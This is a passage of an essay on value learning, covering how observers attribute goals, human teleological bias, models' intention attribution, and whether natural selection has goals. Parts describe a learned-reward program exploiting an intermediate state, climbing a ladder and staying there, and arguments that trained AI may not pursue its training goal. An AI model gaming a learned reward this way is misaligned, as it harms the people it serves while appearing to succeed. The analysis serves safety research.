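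Representations are also hard to identify. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that a mouse could learn to search for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to identify a network's task from its internal numbers. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, but the experiment is weak evidence for that because the networks only sorted points and did no planning. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that the fault may lie in the program that examined the networks.

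### Whether goals depend on who is looking

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict people's behavior particle by particle. They would not need the intentional stance, so it might seem that people have wants only from the point of view of less capable observers.

Dennett argues that observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. Suppose Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They could predict every movement of his fingers and still miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

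Successful prediction is a good reason to think that people have goals, but it leaves room for disagreement about which goals they have. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. Both predict most of what she does and treat their failures as noise. They sometimes disagree, perhaps over whether she will order steak or lobster, and in one case over whether she will kill herself. Dennett thinks that both could do equally well in the long run, with no deeper fact to show which of them had described her real beliefs. An observer would then have to choose between the interpretations on practical grounds. This need not matter to someone who only bets on Ella's behaviour, but a value learner that used Brown's interpretation would treat her differently from one that used Jones's.

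*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that agency itself also depends on the observer. In the paper's account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. The paper argues that each of these four conditions depends on a prior choice, and it calls the four choices together a reference frame.

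- **Boundary:** someone using a stick can be treated as ending at the hand or at the tip of the stick.
- **Source of action:** whether a thing causes its own actions depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model.
- **Goal:** a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, unless the observer has a principle for dismissing such goals.
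- **Adaptation:** a program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if its rule has to change.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once the frame is fixed there is only one right answer. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track. A person also counts as an agent with or without the stick, while a rock counts as one only if the frame is chosen to make it one. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument rather than a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible criterion.

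Predictive success would not always tell a value learner how many agents it is observing. Suppose it sees only the weekly shopping of a couple who share a kitchen. It could model the household as one agent or each person as a separate agent, and both models might predict the shopping equally well. If the learner gave every agent equal weight, the choice of model would determine whether the couple together counted as much as a neighbour who lives alone, or twice as much.

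### Whether the mouse wants cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise a formal measure that scores a thing by how well its behaviour fits the hypothesis that it is pursuing a given goal. The standard example is a mouse looking for cheese in a grid. In one of their variants, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so random wandering looks the same as perfect pursuit. Water that reaches the sea by any available route raises the same problem. A measure can require that the mouse's choices affect the outcome, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether they do depends on how the modeller describes the outcome.

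The granularity problem is harder to fix. A mouse that heads for the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and it may want to eat now or later. In general, an observer has to distinguish a goal that consists of conditions p₁ to pₙ from one that also includes pₙ₊₁. Replacing the cheese with another food would rule out some possibilities but leave others.

The reason for a choice matters more to someone who wants to help than to someone who only wants to predict. A person who has tea on 8 days out of 10 may like tea, may be avoiding the caffeine in coffee, or may take whatever is in the nearer cupboard. A learner could respond by buying more tea in the first case, buying decaffeinated coffee in the second, or rearranging the cupboards in the third.

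Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a modelling framework fits a system. Uncertainty about how specifically to describe a goal does not by itself support so broad a conclusion. A doctor can be unsure which virus a patient has and still be sure that she is ill. Likewise, doubt about whether a mouse wants cheese or any food is no reason to treat it like a stone, which has no goals. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing systems in realistic simulations without attributing goals to them. That may be useful for safety testing, but a value learner has to attribute goals because its purpose is to find out what people want.

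### Good predictions do not settle whom to serve

Instrumentalists, who treat talk of goals as a tool for prediction, can readily accept step 2 but have little reason to accept step 3. Realists have more reason to accept step 3 but less to accept step 2. Dennett's position lies between these views, but the argument still fails if we adopt it. He wrote that people treat chess computers as having beliefs and desires regardless of the computers' "position or lack of position in the community of moral agents".

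How well the intentional stance predicts something's behavior is also a poor guide to what we owe it. The stance predicts a chess program very well, but nobody thinks we owe the program a win. Dennett notes that some people are so unpredictable from the intentional stance that others abandon it and rely on known patterns of response, as an asylum attendant might with a patient. We owe the patient good care no matter how badly the stance predicts her behavior, but a value learner that gave weight in proportion to predictive success would give the chess program more weight than her.

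## Why people, and models trained on their writing, see purposes in processes

In most of the studies described so far, a person decided what to treat as an agent, so people's habits of seeing purposes affect value learning. People also wrote most of the text that language models learn from.

Psychologists study two such habits. Anthropomorphism is attributing human mental traits to nonhuman things, as when a driver says the car hates cold mornings. Teleological bias is the tendency to explain things by a purpose they don't have, as when someone says it rains so that crops can grow. The two often occur together, but someone can believe that rain has a purpose without believing that it has a mind.

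### Triangles that fight over a disc

*An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944) describes the best-known demonstration of anthropomorphism. Heider and Simmel showed 34 undergraduates a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They then asked the students to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, although by the end she was calling the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds.

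Heider and Simmel told another 36 students to treat the shapes as people, and the students agreed closely about each shape's character. All but one called the large triangle aggressive, a bully or something similar, and 33 thought the disc went into the house to hide or escape the fight. Another 44 students saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner and the disc had come to kill him.

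Heider and Simmel, however, moved the film's pieces by hand, so it does not show a natural process. In their list of scenes, they wrote that the large triangle chases the others twice around the house, and they explained that a purely geometrical description would be too complicated to follow. Dennett claims the same advantage of simplicity for the intentional stance, and the students were arguably right to use it. The experiment shows how little people need to see before they describe goals, but not that they see goals in random movement.

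The students also took sides. One of the original 34, whom nobody had told to see the shapes as people, called the large triangle "the villain" and the small one "our hero". Of the 36 who answered questions about the shapes' characters, 17 described the small triangle as brave, heroic or something similar. Someone who hopes the small triangle gets away has attributed a goal to it and also started to give that goal some weight.

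According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Heider later proposed that intentional action differs from other events because the means vary while the end stays the same, so someone who fails to reach a goal in one way will try another. This is close to Bennett's unity condition.

Babies seem to use a related rule before they can talk. In *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age*, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues (1995) repeatedly showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. Then they removed the barrier. Babies tend to look longer at things they do not expect, and these babies looked longer when the small circle made its usual jump than when it went straight across, even though the straight path was new to them. Other babies, who had seen the same jump when the barrier was not in the circle's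 way, showed no such difference. The babies in the main group apparently expected the circle to take an efficient route to its goal. In 1999 the same researchers found the effect at nine months but not at six, and it did not depend on the circle seeming to move under its own power.

This is a useful expectation to have about people, but a river would meet it too.

Psychologists disagree about how people work out the goal behind an action. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (2024) lists inverse planning among the theories, which holds that people do much the same calculation as an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) program. If the theory is right, people and value learners both start by assuming that there is a planner to understand.

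### Trees that make oxygen for animals

Young children give purposes to things that few adults would call agents. In the interview *Do leaves exist to provide shade* (2012), the psychologist Deborah Kelemen says some children explain that rivers exist so that crocodiles have a place to live, and that rocks are pointy so that animals won't sit on them and smash them. *Why Are Rocks Pointy?* (Kelemen, 1999) compared American children in the first, second and fourth grades with adults, and found that the children favoured purpose explanations for a much wider range of natural things. When Kelemen described to children how such things form physically before asking the questions, only the fourth-graders shifted away from purpose explanations at all.

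Adults mostly grow out of this, but perhaps not completely. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) asked physicists, chemists and geologists at leading American universities to judge explanations as true or false, with or without a strict time limit. Some explanations gave false purposes for natural events, such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Scientists who had to hurry accepted more of these, but stayed accurate on the control sentences. Overall, scientists accepted fewer than undergraduates did but no fewer than humanities scholars, so the improvement seems to come from long education in general rather than scientific training. Kelemen and her colleagues concluded that purpose explanations are a default that adults must work to suppress.

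Rottman, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influences on the teleological stance*, list further American and Irish samples with the same result, and one unpublished failure to replicate it. They also repeated the experiment in Beijing with 105 students, who judged 100 sentences in Mandarin. Thirty of the sentences gave false purposes for natural events. The rest were controls about ordinary causes and human purposes, such as the true statement that women put on perfume to smell pleasant. Students in the hurried group had at most 5.3 seconds per sentence, just enough to read it and respond. They made 14 per cent more errors than the unhurried group on the false purposes and 6 per cent more on the controls.

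That difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.041), and another of the study's results does not fit well with the idea of suppression. The students also took the Stroop test, which measures how well people hold back an automatic response by having them name the colour of the ink while ignoring a word that spells a different colour. If suppression were at work, students who did badly on this test should have accepted more false purposes, but there was no relationship (r = 0.06). Knowledge was more strongly related, with students who scored higher on tests of biology and earth science accepting fewer false purposes (r = −0.35 and −0.30).

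It is also unclear what someone who presses "true" believes. One of the sentences was "Germs mutate in order to become drug resistant". This is false as a claim about why mutations occur, but a student in a hurry could easily read "in order to" as a loose way of saying "with the result that", which would make the sentence roughly right. The experiments are good evidence that people readily accept the language of purpose, but weaker evidence that people think germs want anything. Kelemen and her colleagues also did not ask whether people should help the germs become drug resistant.

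### Whether purpose talk implies a designer

Kelemen's explanation is that people extend to nature a habit they learned from intentions and tools. A chair is for sitting on because somebody made it for that, and people treat a river as if somebody had made it for crocodiles. The psychologists bethany ojalehto, Sandra Waxman and Douglas Medin proposed instead in 2013 that people who talk like this are often describing how living things depend on one another. For example, saying that earthworms tunnel "in order to aerate the soil" connects the worms with the soil they live in, whereas saying that they tunnel because they move towards moisture and food describes only the worms.

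This matters for a system that learns values from people's writing. If Kelemen is right, the sentence about earthworms contains at least a hint that somebody or something intended the soil to have air. But if ojalehto and her colleagues are right, a system that inferred a goal from the sentence would have misunderstood it.

Rottman and colleagues tried to settle the question by comparing cultures. Chinese adults pay more attention to relations than Americans do. When asked to group a monkey, a panda and a banana, for example, they tend to put the monkey with the banana, while Americans put it with the panda. If purpose talk expresses relations, Chinese students should accept more of it than Western students, but they accepted less. Western students in earlier studies had accepted more than half of the false purposes on average, and the Chinese students' average was well below that.

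This result is not decisive, because the Chinese students differed from the Western ones in at least two ways that could have opposite effects. They had grown up with officially atheist schooling, which on Kelemen's account should make purpose explanations less attractive, and this could have hidden any effect of thinking in relations. Within the Beijing group, belief in gods did not predict how many false purposes a student accepted (r = 0.08). But hardly anyone believed in gods (the average was 1.81 on a scale from 1 to 5), so the study had little chance of detecting a link.

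Evidence from other places is just as hard to interpret. In Israel, secular Jewish children were much less inclined than orthodox ones to attribute purposes to kinds of animals and people, which suggests that religion plays some part. Quechua speakers in Peru gave more unwarranted purpose explanations, as researchers had predicted from their greater religiosity, shorter schooling and agricultural life. But farmers also have good reason to notice how plants, animals and soil depend on one another, so ojalehto and her colleagues could have predicted the same result. Roma adults without formal schooling give broad purpose explanations too. The tendency appears in enough places that it is probably not just a product of Western religion, but it is still unclear what people mean by these explanations. Asking people to explain their answers would be more informative than collecting more true-or-false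 judgements.

### When people treat a thing as a person

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On Seeing Human*, proposed three factors that make people more likely to anthropomorphise. One is how readily knowledge about people comes to mind. People know much more about being human than about being anything else, so they fall back on that knowledge when a thing resembles a person. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* names shape, voice and gestures as features of robots that prompt people to do this.

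The other two factors are motives. One is the desire to understand, predict and control what goes on around us, which psychologists call effectance motivation. Treating a thing as a person is a quick way to make sense of it. The other is the desire for company. People who lack company should be more inclined to find it in objects.

The prediction that lonely people anthropomorphise more has not held up well. In *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) repeated an influential 2008 study, this time with 885 Americans, and found little or no link between the two. They did find that people anthropomorphised gadgets more when they felt less able to control them. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people look for a mind in things they are struggling to control.

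On this theory, it is natural for investors to anthropomorphise a stock market, because it matters a great deal to them and they can neither control it nor predict it reliably. This holds even though a market has no face or voice and few people turn to it for company.

### Prices that climb and fall

Financial journalists describe markets as agents every day. For *Metaphors and the market* (2006), Morris, Sheldon and colleagues collected 1,454 descriptions of the three main American share indices from a nightly television programme between January and June 2000. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis sorted them into three kinds. Of these, 569 (39 per cent) described the index as doing something deliberate, such as jumping or fighting its way upward. Another 433 described it as moving like an object, such as by dropping off a cliff. The remaining 452 only reported that it had closed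 up or down. Morris and colleagues chose indices over single companies because "Apple picked up its pace" might refer to Apple's staff, whereas an index covers many firms that do not act together.

Commentators used more agent metaphors on days when prices rose and more object metaphors on days when they fell. The correlation between the day's gain and the share of agent metaphors was a modest 0.27. The pattern also appeared in a falling market and in a laboratory experiment. Morris and colleagues suggest that people associate upward movement with living things because animals can climb a slope, while stones only roll down it. Anyone who learned about markets from this commentary could get the impression that markets try to rise and outside forces drag them down, although every trade has both a buyer and a seller, whether prices are rising or falling.

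The metaphors also affect what readers expect. In another experiment, Morris and colleagues showed students at Cornell University six days of prices for the Nasdaq index, either as a graph or as a row of numbers. Each day came with a comment that used an agent metaphor, an object metaphor or neither. The students predicted the next day's closing price on a scale from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher). Subtracting their average rating after falls from their average rating after rises shows how strongly they expected a trend to continue:

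| Commentary | Prices shown as a graph | Prices shown as numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent metaphor | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Object metaphor | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| No metaphor | 0.42 | 0.93 |

Economists generally find that one day's movement does not predict the next day's, so a well-informed student would have scored about zero. Agent metaphors raised the score significantly compared with the other comments combined. Morris and colleagues attribute this to our tendency to trace people's actions to lasting aims or traits, and so to expect more of the same. A student who reads that the index "climbed" therefore expects it to keep climbing.

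The students may instead have taken "climbed" as a hint that the commentator expected further rises. In support of this explanation, when Morris and colleagues adjusted for what each student thought the commentator expected, the metaphors no longer reliably affected the student's own forecast. They reply that a hint should work equally well with a row of numbers, whereas the metaphors had more effect with a graph, where the price visibly moves. But for the students' own forecasts, the difference between graph and numbers was not statistically significant. The sample size is also uncertain, because the paper reports 64 participants but its statistical tests imply about 108. The wording does seem to change forecasts, but the students may not have thought of the market as an agent.

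### Whether language models inherit the habit

Language models learn from text that describes indices as fighting and germs as mutating in order to resist drugs, as well as from textbooks that correct such descriptions. It would not be surprising if the models picked up the habit of attributing purposes to processes, but there is little evidence. There seem to be no published experiments that give a language model Kelemen's sentences or test whether it ascribes wishes to markets and institutions.

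*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment. It tested nine models that accept images as well as text, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on twelve short animations of moving triangles from earlier psychological research. In four animations one triangle persuades, mocks or deceives another, in four one chases or follows another, and in four the triangles drift independently. Each model described what happened, and three other language models scored the descriptions from 0 to 5 for how much intention they attributed to the triangles.

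The models' descriptions attributed less intention to the animations than people's do. For animations showing persuasion, mockery or deceit, the models' average intention score was 2.31, compared with 4.3 for typical adults and 2.9 for autistic adults in an earlier study. All nine models scored below the typical adult average. Their average scores were 1.97 for chasing and 0.92 for drifting. If models had inherited a strong tendency to see minds everywhere, one would expect their descriptions to attribute more intention than people's.

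However, each model received sixteen still frames in a single image, while the adults had watched the animations. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020) describes an experiment in which people used far fewer anthropomorphic terms when they saw still frames from Heider and Simmel's film. Four of the models were also given the frames in reverse order, and their average score barely changed, whereas Heider and Simmel's students told noticeably different stories when the film ran backwards. The models may therefore have been matching arrangements of shapes without following the action. The comparison is rougher still because human raters had scored the adults' descriptions.

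For value learning, the drifting triangles are the most relevant part of the experiment, because any intention a system attributes to them is a mistake. A score of 0.92 out of 5 is low, and Zhang and colleagues found that the models were fairly close to typical adults on these animations. But the triangles are an easy case, since a market that recovers after every fall looks much more purposeful.

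Other research suggests that models are good at recognising intentions. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* found that models were better at understanding what people intend than at working out what those people can see, in tests that included cartoons and ambiguous real-life scenes. This skill is different from seeing intentions where there are none, but a system that looks for a purpose in every scene could do well on many such tests.

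Other biases also provide indirect evidence. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) cites studies in which irrelevant numbers influenced language models' estimates, and in which models judged two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. People make both mistakes, and models may have learned them from human writing. But *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that copying from people by itself explains little of the full range of biases in models. A bias common in human writing may therefore be weak or absent in a model, so it is better to test for teleological bias directly than to assume it.

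Asking a model whether germs mutate to become resistant would be a weak test, since it could have learned the textbook correction and still reason badly elsewhere. Morris and colleagues' experiment would be more revealing and easy to adapt. Researchers could give a model the same prices with the three kinds of comment and see whether "climbed" changes its forecast. To test goal adoption as well, they could let the model trade for a client and see whether it gives up some of the client's money to move the index toward its supposed goal.

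## Whether natural selection has a goal

Biologists often attribute goals to living things, which is mostly useful. They write that a swallow flies south to escape the cold, or that a cactus grows spines to stop animals eating it. But Step 1 of the argument requires that attributing goals also helps predict natural selection itself, not only the swallows and cacti it has produced.

### Treating an organism as an agent

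The philosopher Samir Okasha separates these two uses of goals in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). According to Robert Wilson's review of the book, Okasha thinks biologists are usually justified in treating an organism as an agent but often confuse themselves when they treat selection as one. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) says more bluntly that anyone who accepts Darwin's theory has to give up the idea that evolution itself has a goal.

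Even for organisms, the goal is often a figure of speech. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and a biologist might say that the bees want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha points out that a bee's nervous system is too simple for such a wish. The statement is shorthand for why the behaviour evolved, and it is harmless as long as nobody takes it as a description of what goes on inside the bee. Gardner (2019) defends the practice by arguing that people are very good at solving problems about agents with goals. Biologists who think this way notice patterns that they would miss if they tracked only gene frequencies.

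Okasha argues that people who describe an organism as having a goal are making a real assumption, which he calls unity of purpose. Only a whole organism can have a goal, though a single trait can have a function. So anyone who says that a fly is trying to reproduce is assuming that its traits evolved because they all contributed to one thing, the fly's fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring it leaves.

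Males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* normally make equal numbers of sperm carrying an X chromosome, which produce daughters, and sperm carrying a Y, which produce sons. In some males, genes on the X chromosome destroy all the sperm that carry a Y. Suppose a normal male has 100 offspring, of which 50 inherit his X, while an affected male has only 70 because he has fewer sperm, but all 70 inherit his X. The affected male has 30 fewer offspring but passes on 20 more copies of the genes on his X chromosome, so those genes can spread. Okasha warns that a biologist who treated this fly as a fully unified agent would not understand what was happening to its sperm.

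Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees, and that people remain agents although their wishes often conflict. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria, small structures inside each cell, stop the plant from making pollen. Okasha treats this outcome as a goal of the mitochondrial genes, not the plant, but Wilson sees no reason not to say that the plant tolerates it. Wilson is right that there is no obvious cut-off for how unified an agent must be. But "tolerates" would fit whatever happened to the plant's pollen, so it is no more useful for prediction than the beliefs that Dennett's critics proposed for the lectern.

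Conflict of this kind is usually limited because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing it, so attributing goals to a fly works most of the time. Attributing goals to selection works much less well. Selection favours the sperm-destroying genes, but it would also favour any gene on the fly's other chromosomes that disabled them, since those chromosomes gain nothing from the loss of sperm. Anyone who treated selection as a single agent would have to say that it was promoting both the destruction of sperm and its prevention in the same fly.

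### Fisher's theorem and falling fitness

Step 1 would have a good candidate for G if selection reliably pushed some quantity upwards. The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher thought that he had found one, and in 1930 published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. For a simple population that breeds once a year, it amounts to

change in mean fitness due to selection = additive genetic variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness

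Variance measures how widely individuals differ. Its additive genetic part comes from adding up the average effect of each gene and leaves out effects that depend on combinations of genes. A variance cannot be negative, so selection's contribution to mean fitness cannot be negative either.

In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Grafen (2018) considers a population with three genetic types that leave 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 offspring on average. They make up 20, 40 and 40 per cent of the population, so mean fitness is 0.98. The variance in fitness is 0.0056, all of it additive. Dividing it by mean fitness gives 0.0057, and mean fitness rises by this amount the following year, to 0.9857. Grafen concludes that selection is an improving process and that it improves fitness.

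These three types have the same fitness whatever the rest of the population is like. In many real populations, an individual's fitness depends on what the others do. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Two individuals meet, and each either cooperates or defects. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose these payoffs are numbers of offspring, which behave as their parent did, and that individuals meet at random. With 90 per cent cooperators,

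cooperator's fitness = 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

defector's fitness = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6

mean fitness = 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89

Defectors leave more offspring than cooperators in any mixture of the two, so their share grows. If the share of cooperators is *p*, a cooperator's fitness is 3*p*, a defector's is 1 + 4*p*, and the population's mean fitness is 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which falls whenever *p* falls.

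| Generation | Cooperators | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 2.89 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.82 |
| 4 | 48% | 2.21 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 |

With only selection acting on this population, mean fitness ends up at 1, when it could have been 3. Something similar can happen in a tumour, where the cells that multiply fastest take over even if they kill the patient they all depend on. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch concludes from more than fifty years of mathematical work that when fitness depends on how common each type is, mean fitness does not reliably rise, and populations rarely settle where it is highest.

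Fisher's theorem still holds for this population, but only because it leaves out part of the change in mean fitness. In the first generation the variance in fitness is 0.325, and dividing it by the mean fitness of 2.89 gives a gain of 0.112. The mean would have risen by this much if every cooperator still had a fitness of 2.7 and every defector 4.6. But everyone now meets more defectors, which lowers both figures and takes 0.187 off the mean, so mean fitness falls by 0.075.

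Grafen accepts that mean fitness can fall in this way, but he does not attribute the loss of 0.187 to selection. Selection has no foresight, so he thinks we should measure its effect by the fitnesses that individuals have at the time, and treat later changes in those fitnesses as changes in the environment. Birch replies that selection caused the change in the environment by spreading the defectors, and so is responsible for the loss as well as the gain. Birch seems to be right if the question is what selection does to a population, but Grafen's measure is still useful for a biologist who wants to know which genes are spreading now.

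Neither reading supports step 1. An observer who expected selection to act as an agent that wanted high mean fitness would have wrongly predicted that the cooperators would win. On Grafen's reading, selection always improves something, but the standard of improvement changes with the population. George Price, who reconstructed Fisher's proof in 1972, regretted this "shifting standard". Grafen thinks biologists should embrace it, because what counts as good design changes when a new competitor or disease arrives. That is a sensible view of biology, but it makes selection look even less like a chess player, whose aim of checkmate stays the same throughout the game.

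Fisher compared his fundamental theorem of natural selection to the second law of thermodynamics, under which the disorder of an isolated system never decreases. The comparison is useful because physicists can accurately predict how two gases will mix without supposing that the gases want to mix.

### Whether organisms behave as if they maximised fitness

Once everyone defects, each individual leaves one offspring, and any that switched to cooperation would leave none. Each is therefore doing the best it can given what the others do, even though all would be better off in a population of cooperators. Many biologists look for maximisation in the behaviour of individuals. Grafen (2008) observes in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* that field biologists have assumed since the 1970s that selection leads organisms to act more or less as if maximising their fitness.

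Grafen has spent years trying to give this assumption a mathematical foundation. He defines a set of possible behaviours or bodily forms and asks when every individual has the best one. He proved, under certain assumptions, that this happens if and only if no differences in fitness remain for selection to work on and nothing else in the set would spread if it appeared.

Birch accepts the proofs but doubts that they show where evolution is heading, because a population can meet both conditions and then move away. Suppose a gene has two versions, A and B, and individuals with one of each are the fittest. If the whole population is AB, everyone has the fittest combination, but on average only half of their offspring will have it, while a quarter will be AA and a quarter BB. The gene behind sickle-cell anaemia works like this where malaria is common. One copy of the sickle-cell version protects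 against malaria, two copies cause the anaemia, and the population settles at a mixture in which many people have neither the protection nor the anaemia.

The biologist Peter Hammerstein has compared evolution to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before the last one. A population may get stuck at a mixture such as AA, AB and BB, but eventually a mutation could produce the benefits of AB in a form that parents pass on reliably. At the last stop, each individual would be doing the best it could given the others. This is a good reply, but it holds only if the right mutation appears and the environment stays much the same until it does.

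Birch therefore recommends giving up the search for a universal law of maximisation and asking instead which traits evolved under conditions that allowed something close to it. Step 1 is still reasonable for many traits of many organisms. For example, a biologist might treat a bird, rather than natural selection, as the agent and assume that it lays about the number of eggs that maximises its surviving young. That prediction is testable and may well be right.

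### Liking sugar and wanting descendants

Neither birds nor people need to care how many of their young survive. For most of human history, sweetness was a good sign that a food, such as ripe fruit or honey, was rich in energy, and people who sought out sweet food tended to leave more descendants. This explains why people like sugar, but not what someone eating a biscuit is trying to achieve.

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, described organisms as executing adaptations, not maximising fitness. Eliezer Yudkowsky later made this distinction familiar to people who work on AI safety. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it raised fitness in the past. The human taste for sugar is an adaptation, and it persists even when sugar ruins people's health, whereas a creature that pursued fitness would lose the taste once sugar began to harm it.

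Okasha gives the example of the *Portia* spider, which hunts by taking long detours around obstacles, even when this means losing sight of its prey. Experiments have shown that the spider follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision, which usually leads it along the most direct path. The rule evolved because it helped spiders catch prey. The spider applies it without planning, even though it first appears to scan the ground and plan a route.

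Experiments can also separate what a behaviour aims at from the benefit that explains why it evolved. Some plankton move up and down in the water each day, mainly in response to light, but the benefit is probably that they avoid predators. If a researcher moves a lamp, the plankton will follow the light even though the predators haven't moved. Artificial sweeteners similarly separate sweetness from energy. Diet cola tastes sweet but provides almost no energy, and many people buy it for that reason.

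Suppose a value learner observes a woman who often buys sweet snacks. It could infer that she wants the taste, the energy or, if it was trained on some evolutionary biology, as many descendants as possible. As long as everything sweet in her kitchen contains sugar, the first two hypotheses make the same predictions. The third also fits much of what she does, and it may seem deeper because it accounts for the other two.

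A learner's hypothesis about why a woman eats sugar affects how it treats her. If it infers that she wants the taste, it might look for snacks that are just as sweet and better for her teeth. If it infers that she wants energy, it might replace her diet cola with regular cola. If it infers that she wants descendants, it might treat the snacks as unimportant and suggest that she have another child. In the last two cases, the learner would be acting on the reason her ancestors evolved a taste for sugar rather than on what she wants.

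### Separating ends from means

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, AAAI 2026) describes a problem that resembles this mistake. In its example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

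A situation's reward is how good it is in itself, while its value also includes the rewards that the person can expect to follow. Sitting in a dentist's chair has low reward but may have high value. A program that treats value as reward will act to keep people in the chair.

They use a small model to show how bad the results can be. An agent waits in an ordinary state worth 0, passes through an unpleasant intermediate state worth −1, reaches a goal worth a large amount, and then returns to the ordinary state for another long wait. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. Going round the loop takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the program wrongly learns that the intermediate state is worth 5. By that estimate, staying there permanently earns 5 per step, while going round the loop earns only 105/102, or about 1.03. The program therefore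 stays in the intermediate state, where the person loses 1 at every step, the worst possible result.

Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player must use a ladder on the way to a key. A program trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high whenever the player was on the ladder, because climbing it led towards the key.

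The error can come from the way programs learn from comparisons. A person sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and the standard method assumes that this is the clip with more total reward. But people also consider where each clip is heading. Marklund and Van Roy proposed a model in 2024 that allows for this:

score of a clip = rewards before its final state + value of its final state

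The larger the difference between two scores, the more likely the person is to choose the clip with the higher one. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way and the program uses the standard method on one-step clips, then with enough suitable data it will learn each state's value instead of its reward, up to a constant.

Marklund and colleagues identify the error but offer no method for separating ends from means, and they warn that perfect separation may be too difficult. The 2024 model is an obvious place to start because it has separate terms for reward and value. A method built on it could help with Alice.

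People eat biscuits for the taste, which is an end in itself for them, although a liking for sweet things was once a means to leaving descendants. Marklund and colleagues mention that biologists explain hard-wired desires for food and play in this way. A learner that kept looking for the end behind every means, and treated the evolutionary explanation as part of the chain, would overlook the enjoyment. To avoid this, it would have to count only the consequences that the person expects and cares about, which would exclude leaving descendants because few people eat biscuits for that reason.

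A test from animal psychology may be more useful. Okasha describes how Anthony Dickinson distinguished goal-directed behaviour from habit in rats. A rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then makes the reward unattractive to it. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting from habit. A value learner could apply a similar test to people's reasons. If Alice became convinced that vegetables did nothing for her health and switched to ice cream, health was her aim. The woman with the snacks would presumably keep eating them even if she learned that sugar had no effect on how many descendants she would have.

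### Whether humans are "misaligned with evolution"

Writers on AI safety have argued about a larger version of the same confusion. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, an online dialogue from 2023, opens with the disputed argument that evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, but people do not try to maximise it. Inclusive genetic fitness counts a person's own offspring and the help they give to relatives who share their genes. On this argument, the only process known to have created general intelligence produced creatures that do not pursue what it selected for, so we should not expect AI systems to pursue what we train them for by default. Soares has pressed this argument, and writes in *humans aren't fitness maximizers* that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value. Contraception is the usual example.

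Jacob Cannell draws the opposite conclusion in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He takes evolution's "utility function" to be something like the number of copies of human genes, and estimates that by this measure humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. Because he judges success only by this measure, it does not matter to him that people seldom think about their genes. He adds that if intelligence tended to turn creatures against reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that died out, and we have found none.

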